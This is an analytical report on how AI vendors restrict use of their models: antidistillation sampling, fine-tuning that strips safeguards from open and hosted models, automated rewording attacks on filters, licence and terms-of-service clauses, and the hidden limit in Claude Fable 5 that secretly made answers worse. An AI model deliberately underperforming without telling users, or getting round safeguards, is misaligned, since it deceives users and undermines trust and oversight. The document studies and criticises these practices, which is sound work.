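Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) are more open about payment in *OML*, which stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Under their proposal, people could download a model and run it on their own machines, but every request would need the owner's permission, and without it the model would give poor answers. "Loyal" means that the model enforces whatever policies the owner sets. They have safety and ethics in mind, and they also want hospitals to use good models without sending patient data to a vendor. But an owner could use the same permission system to refuse malware requests, unpaid requests or requests from a competitor. The owner could also raise the price once a customer depended on the model, or stop granting permissions altogether.

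Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers reveal what the model does. In practice, hiding the permission check in the software does not guarantee security, and strong encryption would make the model roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

The version they consider ready for use, OML 1.0, therefore doesn't block anything. It trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report each use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to the public service, and a correct response without a matching report proves a violation. If a host hides a share *α* of its requests and the inspectors ask *n* secret questions, then

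*chance of catching the host = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ*

Asking 100 questions would give a 99.4% chance of catching a host that hides 5% of its requests. In tests on a model with about 7 billion parameters, researchers could embed around 1,000 secret pairs with almost no loss of ability, and about half or more of the pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning.

This is a reasonable way to collect fees from businesses, but it does very little against a criminal who runs the model at home without signing a licence or answering an inspector's questions. Cheng and colleagues say that loyalty requires stopping a harmful answer before the model gives it, so OML 1.0 mainly provides the payment half of the proposal.

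### Answers that teach a rival less

Some researchers have tried to hinder distillation by altering a hosted model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but make poor training data for a student model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines the goal as reducing the student's accuracy by more than a large amount δ while reducing the hosted (teacher) model's accuracy by no more than a small amount ε.

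Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this as the teacher writes. A language model normally picks each token according to how probable it considers the options. Their method scores each option as

*log-probability + λ × estimated damage to a student*

where λ sets how much the second part counts. To estimate the damage, they take a small model as a stand-in for the student and make a copy whose weights they have nudged to make it worse at the task. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then learning from that token would probably pull a student in the wrong direction, so the token gets a bonus.

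The test used maths problems and a student from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher could still answer 70% correctly while producing reasoning that left the student worse than if it had never trained on the answers. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The method therefore preserves much more of the teacher's accuracy than adding randomness does, but every customer gets the altered answers, and in this example three in ten are wrong.

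*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses changes of style instead. In one version, the model first analyses something irrelevant, such as cooking or marine biology, then drops it and solves the problem. The final answer can still be right, but a customer who wants to check the reasoning has to read past the digression, and one who pays by the token may have to pay for it.

Savani and colleagues mention intellectual property first, then add that a distilled model often doesn't inherit its teacher's safe behaviour. That is a legitimate concern, but their experiments measured only how well the distilled model did maths. A model that is worse at maths is a weaker competitor, but it isn't necessarily less willing to help a criminal. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that whether such a defence appears to work depends on what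 the tester assumes a copier can do, and they warn that companies and regulators could gain false confidence from such defences.

### Whether weak protection favours open or closed weights

Most current safeguards on downloadable models take few resources to remove. Bengio and colleagues say a key gap in the evidence is how well the technical alternatives work in practice. They say filtering is about ten times as effective as protections added later, but may also remove useful abilities. Developers seldom publish the tests that would fill this gap. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. OpenAI said the tampered versions did not reach its threshold for high risk.

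Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards.

Weak protection therefore undermines the safety case for locking weights that people can download. A lock on all fine-tuning certainly hinders the clinic but may not hinder the criminal. In the earlier worked example, the limit had to prevent 8% of the harm to break even, and a lock that stops only people who would never have misused the model prevents none.

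The opposing argument is that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make misuse sufficiently burdensome. Bengio and colleagues add that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a safeguard. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modified copy can reach a large number of users, so one skilled person can remove the safeguard for everyone else. If so, only the first misuser would need to spend the tens of thousands of dollars that O'Brien and colleagues hope misuse would require.

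Tse and colleagues see another barrier in the large amount of computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest models. They expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, releases such models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The barrier comes from the models' size rather than from a built-in limit, and it will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

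The weakness of built-in safeguards is a better argument for keeping a very capable model's weights closed than for releasing them with safeguards. A vendor can't recall weights after release, so if no safeguard holds, it can reliably prevent misuse only before then. This argument benefits vendors that make money from closed models, so it is stronger when it rests on tests by people who don't sell them, as much of the evidence here does. It also applies only while no equally capable model is free to download.

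In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that keeping a model's weights private solves only part of the problem, because many vendors sell fine-tuning of models they host. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safeguards from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the downloadable Llama 2. He also argues that restricting downloads without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored channels.

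The experiment shows that hosting a model is not a safeguard in itself. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and a host, unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, can screen the training data, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, and shut it down afterwards. These checks aren't reliable either, since Casper and colleagues list the detection of disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. Gomes's objection is therefore most serious for a vendor that withholds its weights for safety but sells fine-tuning to anyone with a credit card. Such a vendor could answer it by publishing how often its checks catch outside testers' attempts at harmful fine-tuning.

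## What AI and chip vendors' rules forbid

When a technical limit fails or doesn't exist, a vendor can still write a rule. Vendors publish these rules in terms of service for hosted models and in licences for downloadable ones, so anyone can check whether a clause names a competitor or a hazard such as malware.

### Five vendors' terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private, so their terms mostly cover what customers do with the models' answers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals, while businesses sign a separate agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's commercial terms to June 2025. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes a ban on competing models from Google's February 2025 terms for Gemini, and Brookings quotes the same ban in March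 2026. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek publish weights under licences.

In the table, C marks a clause that names a competing product or company, and H marks one that names a hazard.

| Text and date | Competing products and training on outputs | Fine-tuning | Running the model elsewhere | Excluded countries or firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms for individuals, January 1, 2026 | No using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI (C) | Only on OpenAI's servers, where offered | No copying or distributing the service | Countries under US embargo and anyone US trade law bars |
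| Anthropic, commercial terms, June 17, 2025 | No building a competing product or service, including a competing AI model (C) | Only where Anthropic offers it | No duplicating the service, and no resale without approval | Regions such as China, and firms controlled from them (H, C) |
| Google, Gemini API terms, February 5, 2025 | No developing models that compete with the service (C) | Only on Google's servers, where offered | No extracting or replicating the model | Countries not on Google's list |
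| Meta, Llama 4 licence, April 5, 2025 | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Allowed | Allowed | People and firms based in the EU; firms with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| DeepSeek, R1 licence, January 20, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | None |

None of the clauses on training or copying mentions a hazard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta list hazards in separate usage policies, which ban uses such as violence, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic's usage policy also includes a competition rule. According to ConductAtlas, the version that took effect on November 12, 2026 bans training other models on Claude's outputs without permission, whatever the new model is for.

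The exceptions to OpenAI's clause suggest that its purpose is commercial. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to train a model that sorts or classifies data, provided they didn't distribute or sell that model. OpenAI would lose few sales in either case, and neither exception depends on how dangerous the model is. The exception for classifiers would cover a private one that picks out easy targets for fraud, but not a published one that sorts recipes.

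Anthropic's clause is broader than OpenAI's or Google's because it covers any competing product, not just competing models. Anthropic's January 2024 terms already included a clause of this kind, though the company didn't launch a coding tool until February 2025. It added tools for legal and financial work a year later. With each launch, more of its customers had products that might count as competing, even though the clause's wording hadn't changed. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply the clause to Cursor, a coding app that is one of its best customers.

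Anthropic gave both security and competitive reasons for its rule on China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that Chinese-controlled firms were getting around the company's regional ban through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic therefore extended the ban to firms more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Its main reason was that governments could compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services. It added that the firms could distil its models and compete with American companies. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which makes the security reason more believable.

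Meta's licence has become less restrictive about outputs. Its Llama 2 licence of July 2023 banned using them to improve any other large language model. A year later, the Llama 3.1 licence replaced the ban with the naming rule. Llama 3.1 was much more capable, so if the clause had been meant for safety, Meta would have had a reason to tighten it. The 700-million-user threshold doesn't name any company, but the few firms that large are mostly Meta's competitors.

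DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files if they keep the copyright notice. The company also explicitly allowed users to distil the model. An earlier DeepSeek licence had banned military use and several kinds of harm, but the MIT licence contains no such bans. The change gave customers complete freedom to leave, but it also removed whatever protection the bans had given the public.

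### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In 2025, Henderson, who teaches computer science, and Lemley, who teaches law, knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms against misuse. Developers had closed accounts, and Meta had sent legal notices to websites hosting leaked copies of its first Llama model but gave up as the copies spread. Henderson and Lemley think many of the terms would be unenforceable under US law.

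Developers usually enforce software licences through copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so someone who breaks the licence's conditions loses that permission and can be sued for infringement. This works only if the developer owns a copyright. US copyright requires a human author, which a model's answers generally lack, and OpenAI's terms give customers any rights it has in the answers.

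The weights are probably no better protected. Copyright covers a compiled program, which is also a long string of numbers, because a programmer wrote its source code, whereas an automated training process produces a model's weights. A developer could argue instead that the weights store copyrighted works it owns, but this would help the authors and artists who are suing AI companies, claiming that models contain copies of their work. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but a user can replace that software with another program.

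Contract law doesn't require the developer to own anything, but the user must have agreed to the terms. Clicking "I agree" is usually enough, while visiting a site with terms somewhere on it may not be. A contract binds only the people who made it. If a ChatGPT user posts 100,000 answers online and another company trains a model on them, OpenAI might have a claim against the user, but the company never agreed to its terms. The same problem arises when someone re-uploads an open-weight model without its licence.

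Federal copyright law can also override a contract under a doctrine called preemption. Contracts depend on state law, and states may not create their own version of copyright. Genius, a song lyrics website that didn't own the lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, threw out the claim because Genius was trying to control copying by contract. Henderson and Lemley think a vendor that objects to distillation is in almost exactly Genius's position. But the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, took nearly the opposite view in 1996, and many courts follow it. The same clause could therefore be enforceable in one part of the country but not in another.

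Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks does little to help vendors, because it protects only copyrighted works and the Copyright Office doubts that bypassing a model's safeguards counts as breaking a lock.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, also fits these cases poorly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. A customer who trains a rival model on answers from a paid account was allowed to access those answers, and someone who removes safeguards from downloaded weights already has the whole model. Some scholars argue that defeating a safeguard could still count as unauthorised access. A vendor would have a better case against someone who got around its login system.

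### Why clauses against competition are weaker

Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be the hardest to enforce. A ban on using a model's answers to train a rival controls copying and adaptation, as copyright law does, so courts are more likely to find that copyright law preempts it. Courts can also refuse to enforce contracts that harm the public interest, and California law, which governs OpenAI's terms for individuals, voids most agreements not to compete. AI companies would also be in an awkward position if they sued, because they defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use. If a court upheld their terms, websites could use the same reasoning to stop AI companies from collecting data.

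A clause against misuse is more likely to be enforceable when it protects something other than control over copying. For example, a ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to write replies for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its own reputation, not to the copying. Vague clauses and those closer to copyright would still be vulnerable. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once threatened to "come find" users whose infringement cost it money. It dropped the clause after researchers complained that it discouraged them from testing its models.

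These predictions may go untested in court for a long time. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. A vendor that hosts its model can also enforce its rules without going to court. It can close a customer's account, or it can build the rules into the service, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI's business agreement lets it suspend a customer for any breach, without notice if necessary. OpenAI promises to try to keep the suspension narrow in a security emergency, but makes no such promise when a customer breaks the ban on competing models.

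### Private rules or a statute

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute binds everyone, including people who never accepted a company's terms, and voters can object to it. A company writes its terms alone and chooses when to enforce them, and Henderson and Lemley suspect it will enforce the clauses that protect its income long before those that protect the public.

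They also worry that terms may deter university researchers but not criminals. Meta's Llama 3.2 policy, for example, bans removing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. Vendors don't always apply their own rules. Several ban unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice, but in earlier tests by Henderson and colleagues, models gave such advice when asked.

Henderson and Lemley admit that relying on statutes would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, which is the main argument against it. A company can change its terms in a day, and it may see a new kind of abuse long before a legislature does. In the United States, the First Amendment stops lawmakers from banning some harmful speech that a private company can refuse to help with. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips,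 without needing a new law.

OpenAI didn't need a court to enforce its terms in that example, since it only had to close an account. A vendor that hosts its models would therefore lose little if judges struck down its clauses. Developers of open-weight models would lose more, because they have no account to close and the technical safeguards on their models are weak. But they had hardly ever gone to court to enforce their licences. People had modified open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences forbade, and no developer had sued. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that offered such images, under existing law.

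Henderson and Lemley would like courts to enforce some narrow clauses against misuse and strike down clauses against competition. A statute can also support a licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees keep a hidden label in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer could enforce such a licence, but the act itself orders the licensee to stop using the system after revocation.

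### Customers that Anthropic cut off or limited

The best-documented disputes of 2025 and early 2026 involve Anthropic. When it cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in June 2025, it gave less than five days' notice, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Windsurf was taking in about $100 million a year and used a version of Claude by default. Some frustrated users moved to competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" because its capacity was limited.

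Windsurf lost access to Claude because OpenAI was expected to buy it, as Anthropic's chief science officer acknowledged. Limited capacity is a legitimate reason to turn customers away, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company then bought what remained of the business. Windsurf later offered Claude again.

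In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Brookings reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety before launching GPT-5. Anthropic considered this a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception matters because a ban on all testing by rivals would exclude some of the people best able to find a model's faults, but Anthropic would decide which tests counted as safety work.

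In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. According to Brookings, xAI was using the tool to speed up development of its own model. Ramzanali and Rajan call the block an abuse of Anthropic's position, because xAI was Cursor's customer, not Anthropic's. Competitors could easily evade a ban that covered only direct customers, so Anthropic had a practical reason to extend it to Cursor's customers. As a result, a company like Cursor can't promise its own customers continued access.

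Anthropic also restricted tools that ran on its consumer subscriptions. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* dates the change to February 18, 2026. People could no longer use a subscription to run outside programs such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and had to pay for each request through the API. Anthropic said it had not priced subscriptions for such heavy use. It tightened the policy in April. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own tool and then shutting out open-source tools.

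If a subscriber pays $200 a month and an agent working all night uses $1,000 of computing, Anthropic has good reason to stop that, whoever made the agent. The reason is weaker if Anthropic's own coding tool can use just as much under the same subscription. Anthropic could answer Steinberger by publishing what a typical task costs the company in each tool.

Anthropic did not rely mainly on a danger to the public in any of these four disputes. It has also defended its clauses against misuse. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that it allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic probably believes in those two bans, since it gave up government business to keep them. This does not show that it is sincere about its ban on competing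 products, which costs it far less.

### Proposals for equal access

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule for companies that sell access to AI models. The rule would bar a vendor from unreasonably discriminating between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality, and the vendor's own applications would count as customers. Ramzanali and Rajan took the wording from a 1934 US law on telephone companies and trace the idea to medieval English rules for innkeepers.

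Their draft bill would also bar a vendor from charging customers for switching to another model, favouring companies it has invested in when computing power is scarce, or using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. The vendor would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service, but it could still charge more for faster service. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

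They consider an act of Congress the most direct route. The FTC might be able to write a similar rule, but companies would challenge it in court. Brookings supports the idea but thinks Congress is unlikely to act. It also sees little hope in existing antitrust law, which often lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with a competitor.

A neutrality rule could make safety screening harder. Suppose a vendor gives a university laboratory full access to a model's biology skills but refuses a new company with the same equipment and no track record. The company could claim that the two are similarly situated. Even if the vendor would win in court, it might approve doubtful applicants to avoid a lawsuit. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would prompt many such claims.

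Ramzanali and Rajan anticipate part of this problem with exceptions for foreign adversaries, sanctioned companies, illegal activity and security incidents. But they word the last two badly. Under their draft, nothing in the rule shall "require" a vendor to protect against malicious or illegal activity. Read literally, this excuses vendors from screening customers, but the aim was evidently to allow them to screen. Congress could fix this by changing a few words.

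It would be harder to write an exception for customers who have done nothing illegal but whom the vendor can't verify. Vendors may have to serve dangerous customers if the exception is narrow, but can call any competitor a security risk if it is broad. One solution would be to let a vendor refuse anyone who fails a published check, as long as it applies the same check to its partners and to companies it has invested in. Since publishing the detailed criteria could help people evade the check, the vendor could show them to a regulator in confidence instead. Windsurf would probably have passed, since Anthropic had been willing to serve it until reports of the takeover.

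Competition sometimes removes a restriction without a rule requiring it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had limited which cloud companies could sell OpenAI's models. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that OpenAI's revenue chief complained in April 2026 that the arrangement limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. The companies then agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. But a start-up that depends on one model has much less bargaining power than OpenAI, a huge company that had Amazon as an eager alternative partner.

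### What competition authorities have done

In July 2024 the competition authorities of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on AI that created no new duties. They favoured fair dealing, products that work together, and customer choice, and warned that a few companies might control the chips, data and computing power that others need.

In the United States, FTC staff published a report in January 2025 on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. The staff warned that the deals could make switching harder and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the report's finding that one cloud company gave a large AI developer it had partnered with priority over a start-up for access to scarce chips. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law in the report.

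According to Henderson and Lemley, FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. This was one commissioner's opinion, not an agency decision. If the FTC adopted it, breaking a company's private ban on competition could also breach competition law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that a few companies could come to dominate AI models. It then examined several investments under its merger rules, including Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. By March 2025 it had concluded that none of these three qualified for a full merger investigation, so it didn't decide whether the developers treated their customers fairly.

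The EU has come closest to examining a clause that shuts out competing AI products. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots, while keeping its own Meta AI. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for customer service. The European Commission opened an investigation in December, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms there. In early 2026 Meta began letting rivals back in for a fee in parts of Europe. The fee might cover the extra load, but Meta's willingness to accept it shows that the company could have dealt with the strain without excluding rivals.

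This case is about access to a messaging service with billions of users, so a ruling might not apply to a company that sells AI models. It also raises no serious safety issue. An authority investigating Anthropic's or OpenAI's ban on competing models would have to weigh danger to the public against harm to competition, which none of the actions described here required.

### Nvidia's limits on chips

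Nvidia has both imposed limits on the use of its chips and fought such limits. In late 2017 it changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres. The gaming cards could do some of the same AI work as its data-centre chips, which cost several times as much. Nvidia said it hadn't designed the gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks of machines.

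The licence made one exception, for processing blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. Miners also run cards around the clock in crowded racks, so the exception is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's technical reason. It makes more sense if Nvidia wanted to sell expensive chips to AI customers while still selling gaming cards to miners, who were unlikely to buy the expensive ones.

In 2021 Nvidia reversed its treatment of miners and began limiting Ethereum mining on some of its cards. It had said that nobody could remove the limit, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that did. By May 2022 a mining company had software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose. The episode shows that Nvidia could sell chips that restricted a particular use, but also that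 a chipmaker's own mistake can quickly undo such a restriction.

Another clause in Nvidia's licence terms covers CUDA, the free software that programmers use to write code for its chips. The clause, which mentions no hazard, forbids them to reverse engineer what CUDA produces in order to make it run on another company's chips. AI developers have written a great deal of code with CUDA, so the restriction makes it harder for them to switch from Nvidia.

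Nvidia took a very different position when governments became interested in controlling its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in a chip it sold there. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He argued that hackers would eventually find any such feature. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that gave officials a way to decrypt phone calls. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it.

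Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips in China, where customers would be reluctant to buy any that Washington could switch off. But Reber's argument doesn't depend on his employer's motives. Hospitals, banks and power companies use these chips, and an attacker who gained control of a universal kill switch could disable all the chips at once. The mining limiter did not create this danger, because it slowed only one activity and nobody could trigger it remotely.

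The argument is much weaker against location checks, which don't have to be able to turn anything off. Reber accepted optional software that lets owners monitor or find their devices. The disagreement is therefore about who sees the result and whether the check is compulsory, since a smuggler would leave an optional one switched off.

The US government has not settled whether to require location checks on advanced chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such checks to keep the chips out of countries of concern. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, would require them for chips under export controls, but both chambers must still pass the bill. If they don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

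## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's ban on building competing products was only a clause in its terms until June 9, 2026, when the company built part of it into Claude Fable 5. The model came out that day with visible fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

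Anthropic left a fourth limit out of its announcement but described it on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about tests, risks and safeguards. The limit applied to requests for help building the most advanced AI models, and users got no notice of it. Researchers were criticising the passage within hours. Within two days, Anthropic had ended the secrecy but kept the limit.

### How the hidden limit worked

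Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but an AI safety researcher copied the original into *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). The limit applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were software for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful.

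It gave three examples of how to do this. With prompt modification, the vendor changes the text the model receives. With a steering vector, it adds numbers to the model's internal calculations to push the model towards or away from some behaviour. With parameter-efficient fine-tuning, it trains a small number of weights, which it can apply only to certain requests.

Anthropic didn't say how much worse the answers would be. Someone who asked for code to train a model on 1,000 chips might have got code that worked but ran slowly. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) disclosed that early prototypes of the limit had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. It said the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, but that doesn't show how the limit affected users' code.

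Some press accounts, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (The Next Web, 2026), describe the hidden limit as a silent switch to a less capable model. But Anthropic had written in the card that Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. The difference matters because Opus 4.8, a weaker model, at least gives the best answer it can, while the hidden limit made Fable 5 give worse answers than it could.

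Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most customers therefore faced almost no risk, but the risk to the affected organisations could have been considerable. If those organisations together sent 1% of all traffic, for example, Anthropic would have weakened about 3% of the answers they received.

The company gave two reasons for the limits. First, it worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Second, it said that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that an automatic limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

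The limit was much narrower than the ban, which covers any competing product. That fits the first reason better than the second. But the companies that build the most advanced models are also Anthropic's most serious competitors, so a vendor interested only in income might have chosen the same limit.

### What the secrecy did to honest users

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who usually don't. Many objected mainly to the secrecy, because users couldn't tell whether a disappointing answer was the best the model could do or had been deliberately weakened. According to The Next Web, the research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable 5 was degrading the firm's work on running AI models on graphics chips. Nobody outside Anthropic could check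 whether the firm was right or the model was simply bad at the task.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's wording didn't cover medical research, but because the limit was hidden, users had only that wording to rely on. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

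The safety researcher who copied the original passage had asked friends in the same field about it. Hardly any could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Much safety research involves training models and is hard to distinguish from the work Anthropic wanted to block. The limit therefore put off safety researchers it might never have affected.

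Secrecy also stops users from reporting mistakes. When a visible filter blocks a harmless request, the user can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says such complaints made Anthropic's earlier filters more accurate. A company could later widen a hidden limit, and its customers would notice only that the model seemed worse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally defends Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5, rejected the secrecy for a similar reason in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card. He argued that a hidden limit that affects 0.03% of requests but makes people suspicious about 3% of them does more damage than a visible one that affects 0.3%. The 3% and 0.3% figures are hypothetical, but the argument is convincing, because a visible downgrade lowers quality on one request, while a suspicious user has to check everything.

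The hidden limit also resembled a risk described in Anthropic's own system card, that the model might undermine research at other AI developers without being asked. Here Anthropic imposed the limit, so the model had not developed aims of its own, but the result for a researcher at one of those developers would have been much the same.

### Safety or a lead over rivals

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, distinguished the visible limits from the hidden one in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought the filters on biology and cybersecurity could be frustrating but were within Anthropic's rights. He asked why the company hadn't used the same kind of filter for AI research, and concluded that the hidden limit was far more about Anthropic's competitive position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument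 that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

The secrecy is consistent with both protecting a commercial lead and slowing down unsafe developers. A developer that gets a refusal can switch models immediately, but one that gets secretly weakened code may lose weeks on it, which would serve either aim. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have had both motives and considers both legitimate. Internal messages from before the launch, like those the FTC obtained from Deere, would be better evidence of motive than either side's public statements.

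Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had exempted itself. He argued that it would keep using its best model to develop the next one while hindering everyone else who tried, so AI would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over the rest. Howard proposed instead that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, but let everyone else do so. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

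That conclusion doesn't follow, because the second-place lab could use the leader's model to build a better one. The proposal would also help the developers whose safeguards Anthropic distrusts. But Howard's criticism is stronger than his remedy. If faster AI development is the danger, the company with the best model and full access to it is an obvious source. Testing safeguards is a good reason for Anthropic to run an unrestricted model, but not to use it to build the next one. Anthropic's exemption for itself makes sense only if its safeguards are better than its rivals', and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

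Anthropic reported in the card that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing its researchers and had not led to a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If the model had such a modest effect inside Anthropic, it's also unclear why it would be dangerous in a rival's hands. Anthropic could reply that a doubling is a very high bar and that developers with less expertise might gain more from the model. Mowshowitz noticed this tension too and thought the company sets such thresholds too high.

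### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement from its ClaudeDevs account, which frb1's post *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

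If someone asks for help with training software and gets a notice that a filter flagged the request, they can reword it until the notice stops appearing, and a program can try thousands of wordings. The UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack of this type on Anthropic's filters. To block the rewordings, Anthropic has to flag a wider range of requests, many of them harmless. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is slightly worse than it should be, which is much harder to automate.

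But if hiding a limit makes it both safer and less intrusive, Anthropic should have had even more reason to hide the limits on biology and cyberattacks, where misuse could kill people. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle but doesn't solve it. One possible answer is that hidden limits can be dangerous in those fields. If a hospital's security team asked for weaknesses in its software and got a deliberately poor answer, the team might wrongly conclude that the software was safe.

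People also disagreed about whether secrecy would work against a well-funded developer. One commenter on the post guessed that Chinese labs would learn the pattern within hours and treat weakened answers as refusals. Another, also guessing, replied that a lab that had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research would have little to compare the answers with.

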